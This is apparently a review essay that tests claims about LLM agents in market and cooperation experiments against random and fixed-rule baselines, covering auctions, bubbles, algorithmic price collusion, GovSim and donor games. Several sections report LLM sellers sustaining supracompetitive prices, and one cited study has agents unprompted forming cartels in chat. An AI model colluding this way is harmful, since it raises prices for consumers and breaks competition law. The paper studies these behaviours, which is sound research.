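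| Traders in bilateral bargaining | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, refusing losses | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% |
| Fixed rule | 84% |

All four models beat random traders, but none beats the fixed rule. The rule would also reach 100% in Chupilkin's call market, which collects all the quotes and matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Gemini reached 100% there too. Gemini's success in these two markets could therefore come from quoting close to its limit, which helps the market but leaves the trader little profit if others do not do the same.

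*BLAST* (2026), a simulated market for radio spectrum, compares LLM agents with a rule-based program and reports mixed results. In one scenario, the LLM agents achieved 64.9% efficiency in second-price auctions, against 55.4% for the program, but the program did better in direct sales. In the other scenario, the program achieved 75% under all three sets of rules, while the LLM agents matched it under two and achieved 71% under the third.

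### Learning prices from one round to the next

Prices are the best evidence that some of Struski's agents did more than random traders could. In GPT-5.4 mini markets, the average price fell from $2.33 in the first round to $2.13 in the last, and α fell by more than half. Random traders that start afresh each round cannot improve this way. But the improvement requires little intelligence, since Cliff and Bruten's ZIP traders learn from past prices by adjusting a single profit margin. The final average was also still above $2.00, which makes it harder to claim that high prices alone prove collusion.

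An earlier experiment with the same values and costs reached a more negative conclusion. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) used GPT-4 agents and reported α values of 4.17, 20.00, 11.33, 11.83 and 2.67 over five periods. These α values did not fall steadily as Smith's had, so Jia and Yuan concluded that LLMs could not reach equilibrium.

Yet Jia and Yuan's GPT-4 markets were closer to equilibrium than the human markets in both the first and the last period, and they completed five or six trades each time. Their average α was 10, compared with about 7 for people and 17 to 24 for the newer models in Struski's experiment. These results don't show that GPT-4 is the better trader, because Jia and Yuan reported only one series of five periods and matched posted prices whenever a bid and an ask crossed. They also kept the market open until three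 final reminders had brought no new prices, so a turn limit could not cut off trading.

### Bubbles without speculation

Asset markets offer a second test, because traders can push a price far from what the asset is worth. In a 1988 experiment by Smith, Suchanek and Williams, nine people traded shares over 15 periods. A share paid an average dividend of 12 cents per period and $1.80 at the end, so it was worth $3.60 at the start and 12 cents less after each period. Prices typically started below this value, rose well above it and often crashed near the end.

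Duffy and Ünver (2003), in *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders*, reproduced this pattern with programs that do not speculate. On each turn, a program becomes a buyer or a seller at random and quotes

quote = 0.848 × last period's average price + 0.152 × random price

The random price lies between zero and about 4.08 times the share's current value. Programs cannot spend cash or sell shares they do not have, and they become less likely to buy as the end approaches. The previous price counts as zero at the start, so the average quote in the first period is about $1.12. If we ignore the declining chance of buying, the average quote rises to $2.03, $2.76 and $3.35 over the next three periods. The last of these is above the share's value, which is $3.24 in the fourth period. Prices later fall because the range of random prices shrinks along with the share's value.

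The simulated traders exchanged 685% of the available shares over the 15 periods, compared with 703% for people. Duffy and Ünver chose the model's parameters to fit human prices and trading volumes, so this match is not very surprising. The model also tracked experiments with different designs without new adjustments, which is more impressive.

But the height of the bubble comes largely from the multiplier of 4.08, which makes random prices average about twice the share's value. A multiplier of 2 would instead pull prices toward that value. The model therefore shows that bubbles can form without speculation, but it does not rule out that people in the experiment speculated. Prices close to an asset's value also do not prove that traders are intelligent, because random traders with a suitable price range can produce them.

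Researchers often find smaller bubbles in LLM asset markets than in human ones. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that LLM agents keep prices near fundamental value and vary less in their strategies than people do. Struski and colleagues describe it as a replication of laboratory experiments, along with the asset market study by Saxena and colleagues and *Can Generative AI Agents Behave like Humans?* by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes. Comparisons with people can show that LLM agents trade differently, but not whether they trade better than a simple rule.

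*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) includes random traders, who buy or sell random quantities without regard to the asset's value. As LLM agents replaced them, the gap between price and value shrank sharply and steadily. The LLM agents clearly used information that the random traders ignored. A more demanding baseline would be a program that buys below the asset's value and sells above it, since this would also push the price toward that value.

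## Whether high prices set by LLM agents show collusion

Sellers may keep prices above the competitive level because they coordinate, or because they never discover that a lower price would earn them more. Economists reserve the term tacit collusion for the first case, in which sellers have no agreement but each keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to punish a cut. Some research on algorithms defines collusion more broadly. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) counts any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. An experiment can therefore show collusion in this broad sense without testing whether the sellers coordinate.

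### What random sellers score

The usual measure is a profit index, which places the sellers' profit on a scale from competition (0) to monopoly (1):

profit index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ units, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. If each chooses the price that maximizes its profit given the other's price, both charge 2/3 and earn 4/9. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1 for each and earn 1/2 on each.

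Now let both sellers draw their prices at random between 2/3 and 1. A seller's own price averages 5/6, the square of that price averages 19/27, and the product of the two prices averages 25/36. Expected profit is therefore

5/6 − 19/27 + ½ × 25/36 = 103/216

and the index is

(103/216 − 96/216) / (108/216 − 96/216) = 7/12 ≈ 0.58

These sellers score more than halfway to monopoly without memory, strategy or any knowledge of each other. The price range produces the whole effect, much as the ban on losses did for Gode and Sunder's random traders:

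| Sellers | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Random prices between 0 and 1 | −2.75 |
| Both charge the competitive price, 2/3 | 0 |
| Random prices between 2/3 and 1 | 0.58 |
| Both always charge 5/6 | 0.75 |
| Both follow trial and error | About 1 |

The trial-and-error sellers in the last row change their price by one cent every period. They keep going in the same direction if profit rose and reverse if it fell. Starting from 2/3, both soon move upward together, because each earns more when both prices rise, and they end up hovering around 1. Neither uses the other's price, so neither could punish a price cut. The result depends on both sellers moving at the same time and in equal steps, but it shows that even an index of 1 does not prove collusion in the narrow sense.

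### Forcing a price cut

A stronger test is to force one seller to cut its price for a period, then let it return to its own strategy. If the sellers are colluding, the rival should respond by cutting its own price enough to make the first cut unprofitable, and prices should then recover.

In the example, a seller that cuts its price from 1 to 0.75 while its rival stays at 1 raises its profit by 0.0625, from 0.5 to 0.5625. Assume that the seller values next period's profit at 95% of this period's. If both sellers then charge 2/3 for one period, the seller that cut its price loses 0.053, so the cut is still profitable, but two periods at 2/3 would raise the loss to 0.103 and make the cut unprofitable.

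Random sellers fail this test because their next price does not depend on the last one. Trial-and-error sellers also fail it, because the rival changes its price by only a cent.

A seller needs no intelligence to pass the forced-cut test. It can pass by following the rule "charge 1 if both sellers charged the same price last period, and 0.5 otherwise". If both sellers use this rule and one is forced to cut its price to 0.75, both drop to 0.5 for one period and then return to 1. The seller that cut its price gains 0.0625 and then loses 0.125. No other plan of price changes is profitable against this rule either, so two sellers that follow it are colluding in the full economic sense. The test can therefore show how sellers interact, but not whether the interaction requires a language model.

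### Q-learning sellers

The best-known use of the forced cut is in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from a table of estimated profits. The table has a row for every combination of prices that the two sellers might have charged last period and a column for every price the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices, it has 225 rows. After each period, the program updates one entry:

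new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor δ is the weight on future profit. The programs choose at random at first, then do so less and less often. Calvano and colleagues let them run until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues' profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the learning settings they tried, and was 0.85 in the setting they examined most closely. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In the two-seller market, programs choosing at random among the same 15 prices would score about 0.5, clearly below the trained programs. Calvano and colleagues noticed that random pricing scores well above zero, since their index starts high while the programs are still experimenting.

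Two other controls are more informative. Programs without memory cannot punish anyone, and their index was only slightly above 0.12, the value they would get by charging the competitive price rounded up to the nearest available price. Punishment can do little to deter programs that give future profits little weight, and their index was 0.16 with δ at 0.35. (It rose slightly when δ fell further, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on learning.) Both kinds of program scored well below random sellers, so learning lowered prices when punishment could not keep them high.

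The forced price cut produced the pattern expected under collusion. When both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival responded to a cut by lowering its own price to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

### Four explanations without collusion

Critics accept the high prices but offer other causes for them.

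A Q-learning program normally updates only its profit estimate for the price it has just charged. In the two-seller example, a program that has never charged 0.75 while its rival charged 1 has no data showing that it would earn 0.5625 instead of 0.5. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had short-sighted programs also update their estimates for prices they had not charged. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that prices then fell to the competitive level.

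Abada and Lambin argue in *Artificial Intelligence* that seeming collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) likewise finds that Q-learning firms can get stuck at high prices. It classes this as "spurious" collusion because the programs fail to learn that undercutting would be profitable.

Xavier Lambin, in *Less than meets the eye* (2024), attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishments to simultaneous experiments and slow updating, with no causal link between the prices and the punishments. If both sellers in the example charge 2/3 and only one tries a price of 1, its profit falls from 0.44 to 0.33. If both happen to try 1 in the same period, each earns 0.5, and each program attributes the gain to its own price. Lambin reports that seeming collusion can emerge quickly even among programs without memory.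 Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, had already found that programs that ignore their rivals' prices can reach the monopoly outcome if their price experiments have little noise.

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on time scales irrelevant to a firm's objective. Competitors must also start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. They suggest that firms could hardly coordinate this closely without an explicit cartel.

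### The replies

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered Asker and his coauthors in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021). They agree that programs that cannot condition their prices on the past cannot collude, so high prices among such programs must have another cause. But they trace the difference to how the programs explore. Programs that explore mechanically can get stuck at high prices, for instance because they start by overestimating what every price will earn and try each one until it earns less than expected. They maintain that programs that explore randomly learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their earlier controls support this reply, because a simple failure to explore should also have left the memoryless programs with high prices. Lambin's memoryless programs did reach high prices, however, and the disagreement probably depends on details of the learning process.

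The objection that collusion takes too long to learn is now somewhat weaker. At one setting, Calvano's programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about 19 months at one price per minute. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern learning algorithm that can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks at the same rate. Collusion was still not universal, since one-period price cuts were unprofitable in only 36% of the simulations. In the others, the gain from a cut was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

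Firms could also train their programs before using them, but the training transfers poorly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The index then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### An audit of the punishments

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano's market, switched off learning, and examined what the finished programs would do in every situation:

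| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| One-period price cut | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Forced price increase | Rival cuts its price in 94% of pairs |
| Return to the earlier prices after a disturbance | 99.2% of trials, against 70.4% for programs with random tables |
| Most profitable plan against the partner's fixed strategy | Raises profit by 17.5% on average |
| New partner | Price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |

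(The price index is like the profit index, but uses prices.)

The random tables are a zero-intelligence baseline for the forced price cut. Two programs that respond to past prices in a fixed but arbitrary way return to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, because there are only 225 situations and they must eventually repeat one. A return to the old price is therefore weak evidence of strategy, although the trained pairs returned more reliably and almost three times as fast.

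Lopes de Moraes and De Losso place most weight on the finding that in 89% of pairs, every possible starting point leads back to the same prices. They infer that the pair drifts back whatever disturbed it, and they take the response to a price increase as confirmation that the programs are not singling out cheaters. These two findings cannot settle whether the programs are colluding, because the rule that charges 1 after matching prices and 0.5 otherwise is fully collusive and would produce both. It reacts to increases as well as cuts, and it returns to 1 from any starting point.

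The 17.5% gain is much harder to reconcile with collusion. If punishment holds prices up, no plan of price cuts should be profitable, but here one almost always was. Calvano and colleagues had judged about half of their sessions to be in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered single departures from the programs' strategies, while theirs covers whole plans. The programs also faced a seller that cooperated until the first price cut and then charged the competitive price forever as punishment, and 77% of them undercut that seller within four periods.

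Q-learning programs charge higher prices than random sellers, and they punish a rival that is forced to cut its price for one period. But a search for the best way to cheat found that cheating is profitable, which contradicts the claim that punishment keeps the prices high. Part of the gain from cheating may come from incomplete training, since it fell to 10.4% in five pairs trained until their strategies were stable.

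### LLM sellers in the same market

Fish and colleagues put LLM agents into Calvano's market, with two sellers and 300 periods per run. Every period, each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. It was told its costs, but not the demand formula or the fact that its competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through prices.

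Both prompts gave long-run profit as the top priority. The profit prompt repeated this goal and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The sales prompt encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units. Across 21 runs with each prompt, GPT-4 agents set prices above the competitive level. Prices were substantially higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly level, and total profits came close to monopoly profits.

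The researchers compared these results with the competitive and monopoly outcomes. Adding random sellers changes how some of them look:

| Sellers | Average price | Average profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive outcome | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt with a preference for early profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
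| Random prices between competitive and monopoly | 1.70 | 28.9 | 0.58 |
| Monopoly outcome | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

Only the GPT-4 agents with the profit prompt clearly beat the random sellers. GPT-5.2, which Fish and colleagues tested in February 2026, did somewhat worse than the random sellers on average, although its median profit of 29.19 was about the same as theirs.

The random sellers in this table have an advantage, because their price range was chosen using the competitive and monopoly prices. The LLM agents were given only their cost of 1 and a ceiling of about 4.50. Sellers drawing random prices from that whole range would have an index of about −0.75, far below that of any LLM agent. Finding the profitable range therefore took some skill, which GPT-4 showed when it was the only seller in a market and found the monopoly price in all three runs. But this is skill at raising one's own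 profit, so an index near one half does not show that two agents coordinated once they had found the range.

Random choice is an even harder baseline to beat in the auctions that Fish and colleagues ran. Two agents bid for an item worth v to each of them, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. In equilibrium both bid v and earn nothing. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits earned 0.115v on average. This is above the equilibrium profit, as it would be under collusion, but below the v/6 (about 0.167v) that bidders would earn on average by drawing their bids at random between 0 and v.

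### Evidence that the agents fear price wars

The agents' written plans offer another kind of evidence. Of 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations from an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its insights. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038.

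Because the effects were opposite, erasing the insights is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment shows that agents act on what their plans say, which a random seller would not do. It is weaker evidence of how much fear of price wars contributed to the original prices, since the effect is small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92 and few plans mentioned price wars.

Fear of retaliation would be rational only if rivals retaliated. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' previous prices:

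| | Profit prompt | Sales prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of own previous price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Effect of competitor's previous price | 0.103 | 0.022 |

They describe the positive effects as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. With the profit prompt, however, a competitor's 10-cent cut would lower the agent's next price by only about one cent, and the effect would then fade. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts its price by 0.10 for a single period, its profit rises by about 2.8 units. The estimated response costs it about 1.1 units over all later periods, so the cut is profitable. The agents could react more strongly to large or unexpected cuts than the average response suggests, but only a forced cut would reveal this. The Q-learning programs responded to a cut by lowering their price by 13%.

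The agents also reacted weakly to a prompt meant to make them impatient, although impatience had ended high prices among Q-learning programs. Prices that depend on the threat of future losses should fall when the future matters less. But when Fish and colleagues added to the sales prompt that early profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price barely changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. The wording may have been too mild to make them short-sighted.

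The finding that LLM sellers charge supracompetitive prices is well supported by comparisons with both the competitive benchmark and sellers who know only the ceiling. The stronger claim, that punishment sustains those prices, is based on the text the agents write and a statistical pattern too weak to deter cheating.

### Newer experiments and their comparators

Most later experiments still report how far prices exceed the competitive equilibrium. These percentages mean little without the monopoly price. In Calvano's market, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price, and sellers who pick prices at random between the two average 15% above the competitive price. In the simple example, with a competitive price of 2/3 and a monopoly price of 1, the figures are 50% and 25%.

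In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 choose how much to produce, and the market sets the price. Prices averaged 12% to 32% above equilibrium, mainly because the leading firms held back output. The paper infers intentional tacit collusion because the firms could have converged to equilibrium but did not. But less capable agents also fail to converge in markets like this. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted output below the equilibrium level, and restricted it even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory, which rules out collusion in the narrow sense.

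*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also uses the competitive equilibrium, but varies the sellers:

| Patient LLM sellers | Price above equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Theory would predict the decline from three sellers to five, since a cartel is harder to maintain with more members, but not the increase from two to three.

The most useful comparison in this study replaced one LLM seller with a Q-learning program, and prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods. An LLM agent with a fixed habit of charging too much would have kept its price high against any rival, so the result favors the claim that interaction between LLM agents produced the high prices. The paper attributes the low prices to the two algorithms' inability to read each other's signals. A simpler explanation is that the Q-learning program may still be choosing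 prices largely at random in its first 1,000 periods, and a low price is the best reply to a rival that ignores one's own price. Running the LLM agent against a purely random seller would separate the two explanations.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) compares ordinary LLM sellers with sellers given instructions improved by a learning procedure, and compares both groups with the competitive and monopoly outcomes. The ordinary sellers charged prices above the competitive level, but these were unstable and looked collusive only in the aggregate, a description that random sellers would also fit. The sellers with improved instructions kept stable prices, split profits evenly and carried this behavior over to new markets, while Q-learning programs failed to carry theirs over to new partners. The improved instructions included keeping a steady discount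 relative to the other seller and avoiding ties. Because these strategies are written down, a programmer could turn them into a fixed rule and test whether it does equally well without a language model.

### Dividing the market

Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. In an experiment by Ryan Lin and colleagues, which *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate, profit-seeking LLM firms chose how much of several products to make. Firms with persistent memory came to specialize in different products without communicating.

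Specialization needs its own baseline, because the competitive price doesn't show how often firms would divide a market by accident. If two firms each choose one of two products by flipping a coin, they choose different products half the time. If they also follow the rule "stay if you are alone, and flip again if you are not", the probability that they have divided the market after five rounds is 31/32, or about 97%, even though neither firm planned to divide it. Firms with different costs would also specialize under ordinary competition, each making the product it can make more cheaply. A convincing case for collusion would therefore have to show that a firm stays out of its rival's market when entering would be profitable, and that it does so because it expects the rival to retaliate.

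### Missing the competitive price by mistake

All these comparisons with equilibrium assume that LLM agents would find the competitive price if they were not colluding. Struski and colleagues argue that nobody has established this, and their own LLM traders often failed to reach equilibrium in Smith's double auction. If LLM traders settle above the competitive price even when they are not colluding, a high price does not show collusion.

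Struski and colleagues challenge *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues. According to Struski, the paper treats prices above the competitive level, together with repeated one-cent reductions by sellers, as signs of collusion. Struski's traders, both buyers and sellers, also made one-cent changes. They anchored on the first visible offer, even when it came from the opposite side of the market and they had no need to follow it. Such anchoring can produce tiny price changes without sellers colluding.

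The errors go in both directions, which supports the objection. In Smith's market, where the competitive price is $2.00, GPT-5.4's average price was below that in three of five rounds, while Gemini's was above it in four. Anyone who treats high prices as evidence of collusion among sellers would also have to treat low prices as evidence of collusion among buyers.

The objection is weaker for Fish's experiment because GPT-4 could find the best price when it was the only seller, so it had some ability to optimize. Finding the best reply to a rival whose price keeps changing is harder. Researchers could measure that ability directly by matching an LLM seller with a program that always charges the competitive price. If the seller still charged too much after many periods, it would be making a mistake, since the program can't collude. The amount it overcharged would then be a fairer zero point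 for the profit index than the theoretical equilibrium.

### When the agents simply agree

Some agents discuss fixing prices in writing, which is more direct evidence of collusion than high prices alone. In the simulated auctions of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers were told to maximize their cumulative profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels and set price floors, although no prompt told them to. One seller proposed to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Fish and colleagues mention a similar result from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents running simulated businesses.

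A seller that sets prices at random would not send a message proposing a price floor. Such a message is evidence of coordination, which a high price alone is not. But colluding through messages is explicit collusion, so it does not show that agents could do the same through prices alone. Repeating the run without the message channel would show how much the messages raised prices. Replacing the other sellers with programs that accept any proposed price floor would show whether the cartel can hold when one agent proposes a floor and the others simply accept it.

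## Whether cooperation exceeds fixed and random strategies

Studies of cooperation seldom have evidence as direct as a message proposing a price floor. They usually report the share of moves that were cooperative, and very different players can produce the same share. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Over ten rounds, the expected cooperation rates are:

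| Player | Partner is a copy | Partner flips a coin | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 55% | 10% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tit-for-tat players look the same as unconditional cooperators when they play only each other. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake in the first round, they take turns defecting from then on and cooperate half the time, like players who flip a coin each round. A population split evenly between unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors also cooperates half the time.

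Researchers can tell these players apart by comparing how often each cooperates after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. The difference is 100 percentage points for tit-for-tat and zero for the other two. In games with more players, the equivalent is a slope, the amount by which a player's contribution rises with what the others gave. The benchmark *M3-BENCH* (2026) records such a slope alongside the average contribution. In ordinary play, the slope can be positive even when nobody is responding to anyone. For example, if all players give 10 points in the first round and one point less in each later round, their contributions fall together. Researchers can avoid this problem by scripting the partners' moves. They can also change the payoffs so that cooperating no longer benefits anybody.

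### Paying a fair share at any risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used all of these tests on five current models. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If everyone pays 2 every round, the pool reaches 120 and each player keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average, so paying is better for the group only when p is above one half.

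Players that choose among 0, 2 and 4 at random also pay 20 units on average, and their groups reach the target in about 53% of games. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached it in half of their games when p was 0.9, so the success rate at that risk does not distinguish them from random players. But when p was 0.1, none of the human groups reached the target, while random players would still reach it in about 53% of games.

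| Players | Average paid when p = 0 | Paid exactly 2 in every round | Games reaching the target | Paid when p = 0, if told that only their own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 17% | 98% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 99.7% | 100% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 72% | 70% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4% | 2% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 2% | 100% | 36.7 |
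| Random | 20 | Under 0.01% | 53% | 20 |

The two middle columns cover all levels of risk. When p is zero, a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody, yet four of the five models contributed. Three of those four contributed much less once the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered. With this same prompt, Claude and Gemini again contributed about 20 units when the risk was 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low contributions at low risk (7.7) to the fair share at high risk (20.1).

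Most of these models did respond to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted players, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid, and the level of risk explained almost none. But the response can be very simple. Suppose a player pays 2 units per round until its payments can no longer affect the outcome. With partners who always pay 0 or always pay 4, it stops after six rounds, having paid 12 units. Gemini paid 13.8 and 10.9 units in these two cases. Qwen and Grok did worse than this rule because they kept paying after the outcome was settled.

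In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but in the game they still paid the same amount regardless of risk. Misunderstanding the game therefore does not fully explain their failure to adjust. Strong risk aversion could explain it when p is positive, but not why they paid when p is zero.

### The fishery in GovSim

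*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known cooperation test for LLM agents, which is built around shared resources. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. A run lasts 12 months.

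If each agent takes a share s of the stock h, the stock the following month is

next stock = 2 × (1 − 5s) × h, up to 100

With s at 10%, this equals h, so the stock never changes. Each agent catches 10 tons a month and 120 tons in a year, with no memory, conversation or knowledge of what the others are doing. If each takes 15%, the stock halves every month and collapses within six months. If each takes 20%, nothing is left after the first month.

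Fully random agents would almost always empty the lake at once. If each instead took a random amount between zero and one fifth of the stock, together they would take half on average and would usually last the whole year. This difference is due entirely to the one-fifth limit.

In 2024, most models did worse than these simple agents. Across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios, the best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. When agents running on the four most successful models could not talk to each other, they overused the resource by 22% more. This comparison supports the claim that interaction mattered, whereas the resource's survival alone would not be evidence for it.

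Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence telling agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This addition raised average survival by four months, but it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so they had much less to work out.

A replication with three runs per model shows how closely some groups resembled the rule of one tenth. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, report these averages for the fishery:

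| Agents | Months survived | Catch per agent | Actions above the sustainable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: take a tenth | 12 | 120 | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71.3 | 0% |
| Rule: take a fifth | 1 | 20 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told the limit | 12 | 120 | 0% |

GPT-4-turbo agents could only have reached these figures by taking exactly 10 tons every month, including the first, when no one had spoken yet. Negotiation therefore did not produce their restraint, though it might have helped preserve it. With one added sentence, GPT-4o-mini went from matching one fixed rule to matching the other.

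Groups that follow different rules can look the same until something disturbs them. "Take a tenth of the stock" and "take ten tons" both give perfect scores in an undisturbed lake. If one of the five agents takes 20 tons in the first month, the stock falls to 80 tons. It stays there if every agent then takes a tenth. If they each take ten tons instead, it falls to 60, then 20, and runs out in the fourth month. When Curvo and colleagues placed one GPT-4o-mini agent with four GPT-4-turbo agents, the fishery lasted 3.7 months on average. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents instead, it lasted the full 12 months in every run, so those groups must have adjusted their catches.

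In the mixed groups, GPT-4o-mini cut its catch after the others urged restraint. Curvo and colleagues take this as evidence that agents influence one another, and the conversations support that interpretation. But groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, so nobody knows what the model would have done in the second month without being urged. Placing it with four silent partners programmed to take a tenth would provide the missing comparison.

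The replication also included a household version in which agents must remove trash. Curvo and colleagues describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but most models that had failed in the fishery succeeded in this version. A fixed rule about quantities would give the same result in both, so the models were responding to the wording.

Later studies have removed some of GovSim's help or added reference points. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version with neither conversation nor the sentence about the limit. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares LLM agents with a planner that manages the resource for the whole group and with users who act only for themselves. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* starts with rule-based populations. When the resource grows slowly, altruistic populations sustain it longer and selfish ones tend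 to crash, so two LLM populations may differ in survival only because one is more generous.

### Generosity across generations

Selection can also change how much a population cooperates. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a donor game for ten generations. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents could give some of their resources to a partner, who received twice that amount. Donors saw what the recipient had recently given to others, but never met the same agent twice. The six richest agents survived each generation, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

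The main measure was the agents' average final resources, which greatly magnifies small differences in generosity. Each agent starts with 10 units and alternates between giving and receiving. If all agents always give half of what they hold, they end with 394 units on average, and if they always give 60%, they end with 931. If they instead give a random share between nothing and everything, they also average 394.

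Resources rose across generations in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity, because the three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, and the other two with 44% and 47%. If starting generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would still be the three that started most generously 10% of the time.

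Copying with random drift, as in neutral models of culture, would produce some of the same variety. If a lottery chose the six survivors, and newcomers copied them with errors equally likely to raise or lower generosity, average generosity in a population of 12 would rise in some runs and fall in others. Rises in three of five runs are compatible with this. Falls in all five are less so, since all five runs would move in the same direction only one time in 16. In the best Claude run, generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations, about as many as a lottery would produce over ten generations.

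LLM newcomers, however, copy with biased errors. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. Their experiment could not rule out an effect of this bias, and the effect may be large. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, agents solved arithmetic problems, and a model rewrote the prompts of agents chosen to reproduce. When the market removed agents that gave wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When a lottery decided which agents to remove, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That increase was about half as large, though with only ten runs it was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). A donor game with survivors chosen by lottery, and otherwise identical prompts, would show how much of Claude's rise came from rewriting.

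Newer models rank differently on cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models, whereas an earlier OpenAI model was the least cooperative of three in the donor game. The paper also notes that its findings appear to conflict with research on much larger populations, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studies populations of this size, where agents imitate those that earn more and occasionally switch at random to another model or attitude.

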